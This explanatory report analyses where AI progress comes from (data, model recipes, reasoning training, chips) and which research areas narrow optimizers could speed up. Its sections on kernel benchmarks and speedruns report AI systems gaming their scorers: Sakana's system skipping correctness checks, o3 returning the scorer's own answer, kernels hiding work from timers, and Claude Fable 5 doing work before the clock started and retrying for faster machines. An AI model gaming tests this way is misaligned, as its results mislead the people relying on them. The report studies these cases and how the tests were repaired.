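Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments can't show what better data contributes. A study published in September 2026 varied both the data and the model recipe. The researchers took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an openly documented model. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select text likely to improve a model. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so the researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

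With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data gave a 12.0× gain, and switching from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 one gave a 3.7× gain. On a log scale, data accounted for 66% of the total gain and the model recipe for 34%.

However, the two gains do not multiply. Their product is 44×, but changing both together gave only about 15× over the six years, or 1.57× a year. Whichever improvement comes second adds less, so the log shares depend on the order after all. Data accounts for 92% of the joint gain if it comes first and 52% if it comes last, so it contributes more than half in either order.

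The joint rate of 1.57× matches the previous section's low case for software progress, which left out data. So small training runs can show slow progress even when they include better data. These runs used less than a millionth of the compute of a current frontier model, and there are reasons to expect a different split at larger scale.

The benefit of better data may shrink as models grow. A small model can retain only a little of its training data, so careful selection helps it a lot, while a large model has capacity to spare. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, 2026) tested this on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the text, and trained models of different sizes on each version and on the unfiltered text for different lengths of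 time. The unfiltered text gave the worst results when compute was low, but the best when there was enough compute and the models had at least 330 million parameters.

That reversal is still far off for full-sized datasets. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on an unfiltered web scrape of 240 trillion tokens might become the best choice at around 10³⁰ FLOP, far more than any current run uses. Filtering should therefore still help today's frontier developers, but probably less than it does at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

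The benefit of better model recipes, however, may grow. Many changes since 2019 matter because they keep very large training runs from breaking down or make it affordable to train on long texts. A small run on short texts does not have those problems, so it shows little or no benefit from these changes. The comparison also leaves out tokenizer improvements.

### The case that most of the progress is data

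Some AI researchers argue that what is called "algorithmic progress" is mostly progress in data. Ho reviews the evidence in a survey for Epoch AI. At 10× a year, software would have become about a million times as efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024. DeepSeek-V3 uses mixture-of-experts and newer versions of several components, but the two designs seem far too similar to explain a factor of a million. The data changed much more, from loosely selected web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks developers want a model to perform. Developers also buy data on a large scale. Surge AI, a data supplier, had a yearly revenue of over a billion dollars by August 2025.

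Training on text written by a stronger model can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and used about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

Ho accepts that data is a large part of the answer but doubts that it is the whole answer, because some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress. The boundary between data and algorithms is also partly a matter of definition. Self-play, in which a system generates its own training examples by competing against itself, produces new data, but only because someone invented the method. Similarly, mathematics problems with checkable answers became much more useful once developers could train models on them by trial and error. Anyone dividing progress between data and algorithms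 has to assign these joint gains to one or the other.

### Splitting a 600-fold fall in cost

Byrnes approaches the question from the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2. Willison (2026) quotes a comparison by Karpathy that is newer than the $672 reproduction of 2024. The original training took 168 hours on 32 of Google's chips and cost $43,000. By January 2026, Karpathy's nanochat project could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after about three hours on eight Nvidia chips, for about $73. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5× a year.

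Byrnes suggests that the 600× might break down as follows:

| Source | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Optimizations | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

"Learning algorithms" here means changes to the architecture, the tokenizer and the rule for updating parameters. "Optimizations" means work that makes a particular training setup run faster on particular chips. This work mostly corresponds to low-level efficiency, and Byrnes expects it to run into ceilings. The table has no row for spending because it divides a fall in cost at a fixed level of performance.

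Byrnes has no experience training language models and acknowledges that this split is a guess. Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend, a 30% annual improvement in computing power per dollar. Byrnes chose the other three factors to be plausible and to give the right total, so the match with the total of 600 is not evidence for the split.

The optimization factor is especially open to doubt. According to a commenter on Byrnes's post, large training runs with published figures have achieved between 30% and 55% of their chips' peak speed since 2019, with no steady rise. Better use of the hardware is therefore unlikely to have produced a 2.5× gain, unless OpenAI's original run was unusually inefficient. Training with lower-precision numbers, which newer chips process faster, could account for part of the factor, but that part would overlap with hardware gains.

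Byrnes also lists two kinds of progress that the table leaves out. One is techniques that let models handle long texts, which are probably very important but which Byrnes found no way to quantify. The other is changes to what a model can do, such as training it to follow instructions, work with images or reason at length.

### Adding the gain from reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that reach the right result. None of the three breakdowns includes the gain from reasoning models, because one ends in 2023, another concerns pretraining, and the third concerns a GPT-2-level model.

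Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025) estimates the size of this improvement in terms of pretraining compute. Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating the compute of OpenAI's earlier GPT models to their scores on a benchmark, then used it to calculate the compute-equivalent gain of o1, the first reasoning model, over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. The gain was about 9× on a test of difficult science questions. Other tests and model pairs, including two versions of Anthropic's Claude, gave results between 1× and 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. If the rest of software progress runs at 3× a year, a 10× gain equals about two years of that progress.

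Only part of the 10× gain is a saving in training. Ho and Berg compared the newer Claude model with its extended thinking switched on and off, and they attribute roughly half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the new training and half to the longer thinking, or about 3.2× each. The longer thinking uses the developer's computing power with every answer, and it increased the amount of text the model produced by 10 to 20 times. An estimate of training efficiency should therefore count only about 3.2×, and even that relies on the guess that the two Claude models differ only in their reasoning training.

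The gain is also uneven. Ho and Berg found practically no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks they checked. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three of four measures since reasoning models arrived. Those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A 10× figure based on mathematics and science tests probably overstates the improvement in tasks like creative writing.

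### Reconciling the breakdowns

The breakdowns seem to disagree about data mainly because they start from different points and vary different things:

| Breakdown | Period | Compute | Model and training method | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, extrapolated | 100% | Held fixed |
| Recipes combined with datasets | 2019–2025 | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 34% | 66% |
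| Byrnes's guess, software only | 2019–2026 | Enough to match GPT-2 | 44% | 56% |

Gundlach and colleagues start before the Transformer, so its advantage dominates the total, and any contribution from data ends up in the unexplained gap. The other two start from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their baseline includes the biggest architectural change. Data is then the largest remaining source of gains.

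The estimates agree much better on how fast model recipes have improved since the Transformer, with compute and data held fixed. The 2.6× gain from scale-invariant changes between 2017 and 2023 is about 1.17× a year, and the 3.7× gain from newer recipes between 2019 and 2025 is 1.24×. Byrnes puts the gain from learning algorithms at less than 10× since 2018, or roughly 1.3× a year, though that guess relies heavily on the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. These rates are 0.23 to 0.38 doublings a year, compared with 1.58 for software progress of 3× a year. So if 3× is right, refinements to the model recipe account for only about 15% to 25% of it, and the rest has to come from better data, new post-training methods and the growing value of older ideas in larger runs. Magic's results suggest that the share from refinements could now be higher.

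### Some software progress is really spending

Some older ideas become more valuable as training runs grow, and this gain should be counted separately because neither tools nor researchers produce it. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at the compute levels of 2017, and 352 times at those of 2023. Developers had the Transformer throughout this period, so the additional factor of about 4.6 came from using it in bigger training runs. Over the same six years, the Chinchilla rule added 3.7× and the scale-invariant changes 2.6×. Together, these gains come to about 44×, and about 40% of that, measured in logarithms, came from scaling up the Transformer. The true share may be higher, since the Chinchilla rule is also worth more in large runs.

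Forethought gets a similar result by estimating what would have happened if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. In the older version of the figures, efficiency would have improved 155× instead of 21,400×. It would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, so nearly half of the measured progress depended on compute growth.

This part of software progress grows only when developers train with more compute, either by spending more or by getting more computation for the same money. Neither a better component found by a narrow optimizer nor a better idea from an inventor can speed it up. An estimate that counts it as software will therefore overstate how much progress tools and researchers can accelerate.

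At 3× a year, software supplies 1.58 of the 3.97 yearly doublings in effective compute, or 40%. If 40% of those software doublings came from scaling, crediting that portion (0.63 doublings) to spending and hardware leaves software with 0.95, or 24% of the total. Another method is to measure everything against a current Transformer instead of an LSTM. The 0.63 doublings then disappear from the total, because a current Transformer gains no advantage over itself when it gets bigger, and software's share is 29%. The second method is better for estimating what a tool could add, because it compares new work with the models developers already have.

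The 40% is based on progress up to 2023 and may be too high for recent years. Ho noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data and post-training explain that more easily than the continued scaling of old ideas does. But scaling may still matter within post-training. Reinforcement learning can only reward successes that a model already achieves occasionally, so it does little for a very small model. Forethought thinks the value of reinforcement learning probably also grows with compute. Nobody has yet measured how the gain from reasoning training changes with scale.

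## Testing whether a source of progress has a checkable metric

Splitting software progress into data, model recipes and post-training shows how large each source is, but not which of them a narrow optimizer could speed up. Five questions help to settle that for any piece of AI research:

1. Can a program score a candidate?
2. Is scoring cheap enough for thousands of trials?
3. Does a good score on a proxy run predict a good result at full scale?
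4. Can someone write down the space of candidates beforehand?
5. Can the score rise without the improvement it stands for?

A proxy run is a small training run that developers use to predict how a change will affect a large one. For an ideal narrow-optimizer problem, the answer to the first four questions is yes and the answer to the last is no.

### Can a program score a candidate?

Circuit design has a checkable metric. As Novikov and colleagues describe, AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and the new circuit had to pass automatic checks that it still computed the same function. But no program can score a choice of research direction, such as whether a laboratory should spend next year on long-term memory or robotics, because the value of each plan depends on results that nobody has yet.

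A language model can score almost anything, but its scores aren't always usable as a metric. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) used language models to predict which kernels would fail. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an AI chip. The predictions were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error. That was accurate enough to discard likely failures early, while the final decision still depended on a test on a real chip. The predictions would have made a poor final score, because an optimizer keeps whatever scores highest, including failing kernels that the model wrongly predicts will work.

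### Is scoring cheap enough for thousands of trials?

Kernels pass this test too. Lange and colleagues say that compiling a kernel takes a minute or more. At one minute each, compiling 1,000 candidates takes about 17 hours on a single machine.

Full-scale training runs fail this test because they take too much compute to repeat many times. Running a thousand trials to improve a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers therefore use smaller proxy runs, which take far less compute because compute grows with the square of model size when the data grows in proportion. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run of a model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million parameters, or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

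Stopping weak candidates early can also save compute, but it is risky. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared rules for updating a model's parameters and found that the rules' loss curves can cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training. A rule that is ahead halfway through training may therefore not be the best at the end.

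### Does a good score on a proxy run predict a good result at full scale?

Small training runs sometimes predict results at larger scale. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a developer that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. Rankings can also hold across a small increase in model size. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found almost the same order of optimizers at 210 million parameters as at 124 million.

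Data filters often fail this test. According to *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), a dataset can look better than another in a model of 150 million parameters but worse in one of a billion, because the loss falls at different rates on the two datasets.

An invented example shows how this happens. A developer's standard training method is A, and a researcher proposes method B. Let c be training compute in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP, the size of the proxy run. Both methods approach the same minimum loss, and the loss above that minimum is

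A: c^(−0.05)

B: 1.1 × c^(−0.06)

B starts out worse but improves faster:

| Training compute | Excess loss of A | Excess loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.000 | 1.100 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.794 | 0.834 |
| 10²² FLOP | 0.631 | 0.633 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.447 | 0.418 |

The curves cross where c^(−0.05) = 1.1 × c^(−0.06), or c^0.01 = 1.1. This gives c = 1.1^100, or about 13,800, which puts the crossing point at 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. In the proxy run at 10¹⁸ FLOP, B looks much worse, since A could match it with 15% of the compute. In a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, A would need 3.7 times the compute to match B. An optimizer that keeps the best scores from the proxy run would reject B and lose that compute-equivalent gain of 3.7.

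Nobody knows how many real methods behave like B. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's lead over older designs grows with compute, and they raise the possibility that some algorithms hurt small models and help large ones. Such methods would be hard to find because researchers don't usually scale up a method that does badly in small tests. There is better evidence for the opposite error, keeping a method whose advantage fades with scale. Wen and colleagues found that the best new optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

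The obvious remedy is to run each method at several sizes and compare the slopes. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) did this for methods that train a model on synthetic data before natural text. None beat ordinary training at any of three compute budgets, so the researchers fitted a curve to each method to see whether it might catch up at larger budgets. No method had a significantly steeper slope than ordinary training, so there was no clear reason to expect one to catch up, although the budgets tested spanned only a factor of nine.

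Slopes are hard to measure precisely enough for this. If B's true exponent in the example were 0.055 instead of 0.06, the crossing point would move from 1.4 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well beyond the full-scale run. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are also very sensitive to their hyperparameters. With four configurations at each size, they saw no regular curve, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Even then, extrapolating far beyond the data magnified small errors.

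Lourie and colleagues' main test case was an old question about where in a Transformer to put the layers that keep its internal numbers in a stable range. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on placing them before each block ("pre-norm") instead of after it ("post-norm"). Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer with small runs that together used about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. The extrapolated curves alone would not have settled the question, because post-norm eventually won if each design could have its own minimum loss, while pre-norm won if they shared one. The team chose pre-norm because it scaled better over the sizes they had tested and was easier to tune. The proxy runs gave them good evidence, but interpreting it took judgement, which a loop that only compares final scores doesn't have.

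### Can someone write down the space of candidates beforehand?

Optimizer settings pass this test because an engineer can specify a learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.01 and a short list of batch sizes, and a program can search for the best combination. New architectures mostly fail it. For example, a researcher in 2016 could have searched every setting of an LSTM without finding the Transformer.

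Anyone can define a trivial search space that contains the Transformer by including all programs up to a certain length. Almost all of those programs are useless, so the definition only helps if something can propose good ones. Language models can, because they were trained on a lot of published work.

A search over free-form code can find improvements outside a fixed list of settings, though in one 2026 experiment the improvement was a known idea from a neighbouring problem. The task was a "speedrun" to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, as fast as possible on one Nvidia A100 chip. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 started from the record program and sped it up by training on shrunken images before switching to full-size ones. This trick is common in speedruns on a larger image collection, but none of the public CIFAR programs used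 it. Claude Opus 4.8 also listed the trick as an idea, but it wrongly concluded that an existing program already used it and never tested it.

### Can the score rise without the improvement it stands for?

Some scores are almost impossible to fake. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best. Anyone can count the multiplications and check by algebra that the method gives the right answer for every input.

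A speed test that checks correctness on a few sample inputs is a much weaker metric. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. All the test inputs were positive or zero, so the kernel returned its input unchanged. It passed the correctness check with a reported speedup of 374×.

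### Scores that rise by luck

A score can also rise without anyone exploiting the test, because training is partly random. Two runs of the same recipe end with slightly different losses if they start from different random seeds, which are numbers that determine, among other things, a model's initial parameters.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested AI models on another speedrun, in which a small language model has to reach a validation loss of 3.28 in as few training steps as possible. A recipe that falls slightly short could still get below 3.28 in a lucky run, so to claim a record, an AI model had to train its recipe eight times on fixed seeds and get a mean loss below 3.27859. The margin of 0.00141 reduces the chance of passing by luck to about one in a thousand.

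This rule also shows roughly how noisy single runs are. If the noise is normally distributed, a one-in-a-thousand margin is about 3.1 standard errors. The standard error of a mean of eight runs is the standard deviation of one run divided by √8, so one run has a standard deviation of about 0.0013.

With noise of that size, small improvements take many runs to detect. If two recipes have true losses that differ by 0.001, each needs about 30 runs for that difference to equal three standard errors. If the difference is half as large, each needs about 120. Many real refinements are small, so an automated search can end up using much of its compute on repeat runs instead of new candidates.

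Searching makes the problem worse because it selects the best score. If 1,000 candidates are all as good as the baseline and each gets one run, the best of them will appear to beat it by about 0.004. The usual protection is to rerun the apparent winner on fresh seeds. Prime Intellect's strict threshold also helps, but a search that submits 1,000 recipes whose true loss is exactly 3.28 should still produce about one false record.

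Comparing two recipes on the same seed reduces noise with less compute. The results still vary a little because the chips don't execute a run identically each time, but they vary much less than between seeds. In 42 of about 100 runs, the AI models discovered this smaller noise on their own, and several rebuilt their tests around it. Weaker models were also too cautious, discarding small gains that didn't meet the threshold alone, although several together might have.

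Prime Intellect fixed the number of runs and the seeds partly because models in earlier experiments had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

### Scores that rise by gaming

The best-known case of gaming in kernel writing comes from the company Sakana AI. In February 2025, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write faster kernels, and reported speedups of up to 381×. Outside analysts could not reproduce these speedups. A news report, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), quotes the company's admission that the system had found a memory exploit in the scoring code that, in a number of cases, let it avoid the correctness check.

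Sakana's later study, which used language-model checkers, also found faults in the benchmark tasks. One task ended by applying softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to one, to a list with a single entry. The result is always 1, so a kernel that wrote in the answer directly appeared 124 times as fast. Another kernel was 51 times as fast as its baseline because the baseline multiplied matrices inefficiently. Both kernels gave correct answers, but neither speedup would help anyone train a model. When the researchers excluded all the flawed tasks, their system's average speedup fell from 3.13× to 1.49×. They then built a new benchmark that checks each kernel with varied inputs and starting states and measures its running time in several ways.

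Other systems exploited the scorer itself. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, describes a kernel by OpenAI's o3 that searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned that instead of computing it. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), by Lin, Modi and colleagues at Nvidia, flagged 14.5% of an AI optimizer's submissions for gaming. Some kernels did their work where the timer did not measure it. Others saved the answer from the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs, or replaced the timing function.

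Lin and colleagues responded by changing the inputs, clearing the chip's cache before each timed run and checking that the timing functions were intact. They also calculated the shortest time the hardware allows for each task, so any faster result triggers an investigation. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) moves the timer and the accuracy test into separate processes that the kernel cannot access, because testing a kernel alone cannot fully show how it will behave inside a complete AI program.

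These repairs have drawbacks. Lin and colleagues banned a way of running operations in parallel because kernels could use it to hide work, but legitimate programs use it too. People also still review every kernel before it becomes a new baseline, because new exploits keep appearing.

A weak baseline can inflate results even more than cheating does. Zhang and colleagues retested seven leading models with hidden inputs, some of them negative, and turned on a faster arithmetic mode in the standard software used for comparison. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, mostly because of the fairer comparison, so its kernels were on average slower than the existing software. Each model had only five independent attempts at a problem and no feedback, so the result is weak evidence about what a long search could achieve. Training research has the same weakness. Wen and colleagues showed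 that tuning only the learning rate of a widely used AdamW recipe could make training up to twice as fast, so a new optimizer can appear to double the speed only because nobody tuned the old one.

The CIFAR speedrun shows that a model can game a test and still make a real advance. The scorer measured a 22% cut in training time from Claude Fable 5's programs. After people audited the programs and removed the gaming, the best one took 1.828 seconds, 7.6% less than the previous record of 1.978. Some of the false gain came from preparing the training images before the clock started. Fable also resubmitted programs to try to get a faster machine, and had one program wait 60 seconds so that the chip could cool before the timed run. The researchers repaired the test by counting preparation time, requiring one type of machine and averaging over many machines. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also gamed the test,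 but less persistently and ingeniously, which suggests that more capable proposers need tests that are harder to game.

Narrow optimizers can still improve kernels and training speed even when they game the test, since real gains remained in both the Sakana and CIFAR cases after the corrections. But headline speedups from a test whose loopholes are still open should be discounted heavily. People have to find and close those loopholes, which can limit the speed of an otherwise automatic search.

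### Applying the questions

The answers below are provisional. Many rest on a few studies of small models, and a better test or a cheaper proxy could change them. The last column reverses the final question so that "yes" is favourable in every column.

| Area | Can a program score it? | Cheap enough? | Does a proxy predict full scale? | Can someone list the candidates? | Is the score hard to game? |
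|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip layout | Probably yes | Probably yes | Partly: an estimate stands in for the finished chip | Probably yes | Partly: a layout may suit the estimate better than the chip |
| Kernels | Probably yes | Probably yes | Probably yes, if tested inside the full program | Mostly: the code is open-ended but the task is fixed | Probably not without repeated repairs |
| Optimizer settings | Probably yes | Probably only in small runs | Partly: gains can shrink with scale | Probably yes | Probably yes, with fixed data, enough seeds and a tuned baseline |
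| Data filters | Partly: losses on different datasets are not comparable | Probably only in small runs | Often not: rankings can reverse | Partly: known filters yes, new kinds of data no | Probably not: a filter can favour the benchmark |
| New architectures | Probably yes, by validation loss | Probably only in small runs | Uncertain: the curves may cross | Probably not | Mostly, with fixed data and a tuned baseline |

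## Judging the reach in hardware and compute spending

Chip layout did well on the five questions, but it is only one of the things that make each generation of chips better. Much of the yearly 1.49× improvement in price-performance may come from work that no search can do. Spending contributes about three times as many doublings a year as price-performance, and it has no obvious score for a search to optimize.

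### Where better chips come from

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, broke down a decade of hardware gains in his keynote *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). The peak speed of a single Nvidia chip at inference (running a finished model) rose a thousandfold, from 3.94 trillion operations a second in 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. A later talk, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), added the B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion.

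| Source of gain | 2012 to H100 | Log share | 2012 to B200 | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 40% | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | 12.5× | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 13% | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× | 8% |
| Larger chip area | none | 0% | 2× | 8% |

The B200 factors multiply to 4,800, close to the 5,000× that Dally reports.

Smaller transistors, the traditional reason for faster chips, account for only 13% of the improvement. Shorter numbers contributed the most. The 2012 chip worked with 32-bit numbers, while the B200 can use 4-bit ones, which need much smaller circuits. Complex instructions reduce the energy used for overhead. Fetching an instruction and its inputs takes about 30 picojoules, while multiplying and adding one pair of 16-bit numbers takes 1.5. If a single instruction multiplies whole blocks of numbers, the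 fetching energy is spread over many operations, and the overhead falls from 2,000% of the energy used for arithmetic to 16%. Sparsity means skipping some of the multiplications by zero.

Several of these were one-off gains. With overhead down to 16%, removing the rest would save less than a seventh of the energy, and designers can halve the width of a 4-bit number only twice more. *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt's write-up of the keynote for Nvidia, reports Dally's view that each new processor now takes ingenuity and effort to invent and validate "fresh ingredients". Narrow optimizers are bad at that kind of open-ended invention.

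The breakdown has no row for memory or networking, because peak speed is calculated as if data always arrived on time. The peak speeds here are also for inference at the lowest precision each chip supports. Peak speed rose 5× from the H100 to the B200, but only 2.5× with 8-bit numbers on both chips, and the B200 has two large dies (pieces of silicon) joined together. Memory bandwidth rose about 2.4×, and the speed of the links between chips rose 2×. Nvidia rates a rack of 72 B200s at half as many operations a second for training as for inference, so training gained less from the new lower-precision format.

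Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, shows that large gains are still possible without shorter numbers. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) puts Rubin at 17,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second per die, without sparsity. If the B200's figure includes sparsity, as Dally's list suggests, Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast per die at the same number length. Shan and colleagues also report that a Rubin rack does 5.4 times as much inference per megawatt as a Blackwell rack. Nobody has published a breakdown of the gains from Blackwell to Rubin.

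### Placing components

AlphaChip, Google's layout network, places a chip's large blocks, most of which are memories. Its score is a quick estimate that adds the length of the wires to half the density and half the congestion of the layout. The chip's real speed and power consumption are known only after a commercial tool has placed the millions of small components and routed the wires.

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reported that the system produced layouts in under six hours, a task that had taken engineers months. Google then used it more with each generation of its own AI chip, the TPU. According to The Decoder, it placed 10 blocks of the TPU v5e with 3.2% less wire than human experts, and 25 blocks of the later Trillium chip with 6.2% less.

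Other researchers doubted that the method beat older ones. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) compared the method with human layouts, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old search method that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones over time. In their tests, annealing and human experts generally did better.

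Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) that this was not a test of their method. They said the critics had skipped the practice on earlier chips, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, stopped training too early and tested on outdated manufacturing technology. On one public design, a network without practice took 48 hours to get close to what a practised one achieved in six. They also described an internal test from 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts for 20 TPU blocks without knowing where the layouts came from. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied. *Nature* investigated the original paper and upheld it.

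Cheng and colleagues have since revised their study to meet most of these objections. They used Google's own pre-trained network, ten times as many collection processes as before, twice the recommended training and newer manufacturing technology. Annealing still scored better than the pre-trained AlphaChip in six of nine cases and used less wire in seven, though AlphaChip had fewer timing problems in six. On one processor design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 CPU-hours, annealing about 900 and the commercial tool fewer than three. The commercial tool produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases.

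Both sides may be right about their own tests. Google's comparison used real TPU blocks, but outsiders can't repeat it, and it used commercial tools from 2020. The critics' tests are open, but they include only one design that Google has made public. The use of the layouts in production is good evidence that they are good enough for expensive chips, but much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning was the best way to produce them.

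Placement is within reach of narrow optimization whichever side of the dispute is right, because simulated annealing and commercial placement tools are narrow optimizers too. The dispute does affect how much a new tool adds. Even the human layouts in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Google's first paper on the method, came from several weeks of work guided by a commercial tool, so most of what automated placement can deliver may already be part of the 1.49× trend.

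A better score may not mean a better chip, either. Cheng and colleagues took 30 layouts that already scored well and checked whether the best-scoring ones also produced the best finished designs. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship, the score's correlation was 0.40 with final wire length, 0.32 with power and only 0.05 with the worst timing delay. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that quality also depends on factors such as power delivery, and proposes learning the score from experts' layouts. This may work better, but it makes the metric depend on human judgement again.

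### Designing circuits

Adders, the circuits that add two numbers, are a cleaner problem because a program can check that a design adds correctly and measure its speed and size. They are hard to design well because carries can make each digit of the sum depend on every digit to its right, and designers can combine the carries in an enormous number of ways, some of which give faster circuits and others smaller ones.

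In *PrefixRL*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network at Nvidia to search these arrangements by adding or removing one connection point at a time. After each change, a design tool built the circuit and measured its area and delay. This took about 36 seconds for a 64-bit adder, so the team ran 192 measuring processes in parallel. Training still took five days.

The best 64-bit adder was 30.2% smaller than earlier designs at the same speed, and the best 32-bit adder was 16.0% smaller. Savings were typically 12 to 20 percentage points for much of the 64-bit range and 2 to 8 for most 32-bit designs. The adders also beat those built into a commercial tool on a newer manufacturing process, except at the fastest setting. Roy and colleagues did not optimize power because simulating it took too much computation.

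They also tried scoring designs with a simple formula instead of the slow measurements. The search then found adders that scored better than any earlier design. But after the design tool processed them, some older designs were both smaller and faster, so the search's good results had depended on accurate scoring.

Adders take up little of a chip. In Dally's figures, a 32-bit integer adder has about 4% of the area of a 32-bit multiplier. If adders made up 2% of a chip, shrinking them by 30% would free only 0.6% of its area. Multipliers also contain adding circuits, so the saving could be larger.

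AlphaEvolve's simplified arithmetic circuit has gone further towards production. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that Google had built a circuit proposed by AlphaEvolve into its next generation of TPUs and was using the system regularly in their design. This shows that the method is useful, but they gave no figure for the area or power saved.

Search can also change how the parts of a chip work together. *EvolVE* (2026) describes an evolutionary system that rewrites circuit code. On a small matrix-multiplication design, the system nearly halved the number of rows in a buffer and removed redundant storage. Area fell by 7% and running time by 12%, so the design did about 22% more work per unit of area in the same time. The baseline was a human design for a test problem, so a commercial chip would probably have less waste to remove.

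### Searching formats and architectures

Number formats are the largest item in Dally's breakdown, and a program can do part of the design work by search. With four bits, the worst-case rounding error is 33% for ordinary integers, 13% for a small floating-point format and 9% for a logarithmic format. A program can compute such errors for every way of dividing up the bits, then test the best formats on a model. But someone has to think of a new kind of format, such as one that gives each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor, before an optimizer can choose the group size.

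Architecture is harder still. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's simulator for its first chip, Jalapeño, predicts measured performance to within 5%. A search using a simulator that accurate could tune memory sizes or the number of cores, but it would help less with choices like Jalapeño's unusual memory system, which gives each group of cores fast access to its own part of the memory. That choice depends on which models people expect to run years later.

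Manufacturing also includes narrow tasks. Novikov and colleagues report that Substrate, a chip-making company, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of chip printing several times faster. Faster simulations help engineers prepare a manufacturing process, but the engineers still need factories and physical tests to show that it works.

### Better chips and shorter schedules

Chip designers already buy narrow optimizers. Synopsys and Cadence sell tools that search the settings of their own design software. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), a blog post, collects results from their customers. These are endorsements of successful projects, without controlled comparisons. According to the post, many users find the results only about as good as manual tuning.

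A newer case is OpenAI's Jalapeño chip. According to company figures reported by Shan and colleagues, AI assistance made its vector units 8% smaller and its matrix engines 10% smaller. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said in a company podcast (OpenAI, 2025) that engineers gave the model components that people had already optimized and used a lot of computing power. He did not think any of the improvements were beyond human designers, but said the designers would have needed another month to reach them.

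| Tool and use | Better chip | Shorter design time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, Trillium | 6.2% less wire in placed blocks | Hours instead of weeks or months for a layout |
| PrefixRL, 64-bit adders | Up to 30.2% less adder area | None reported |
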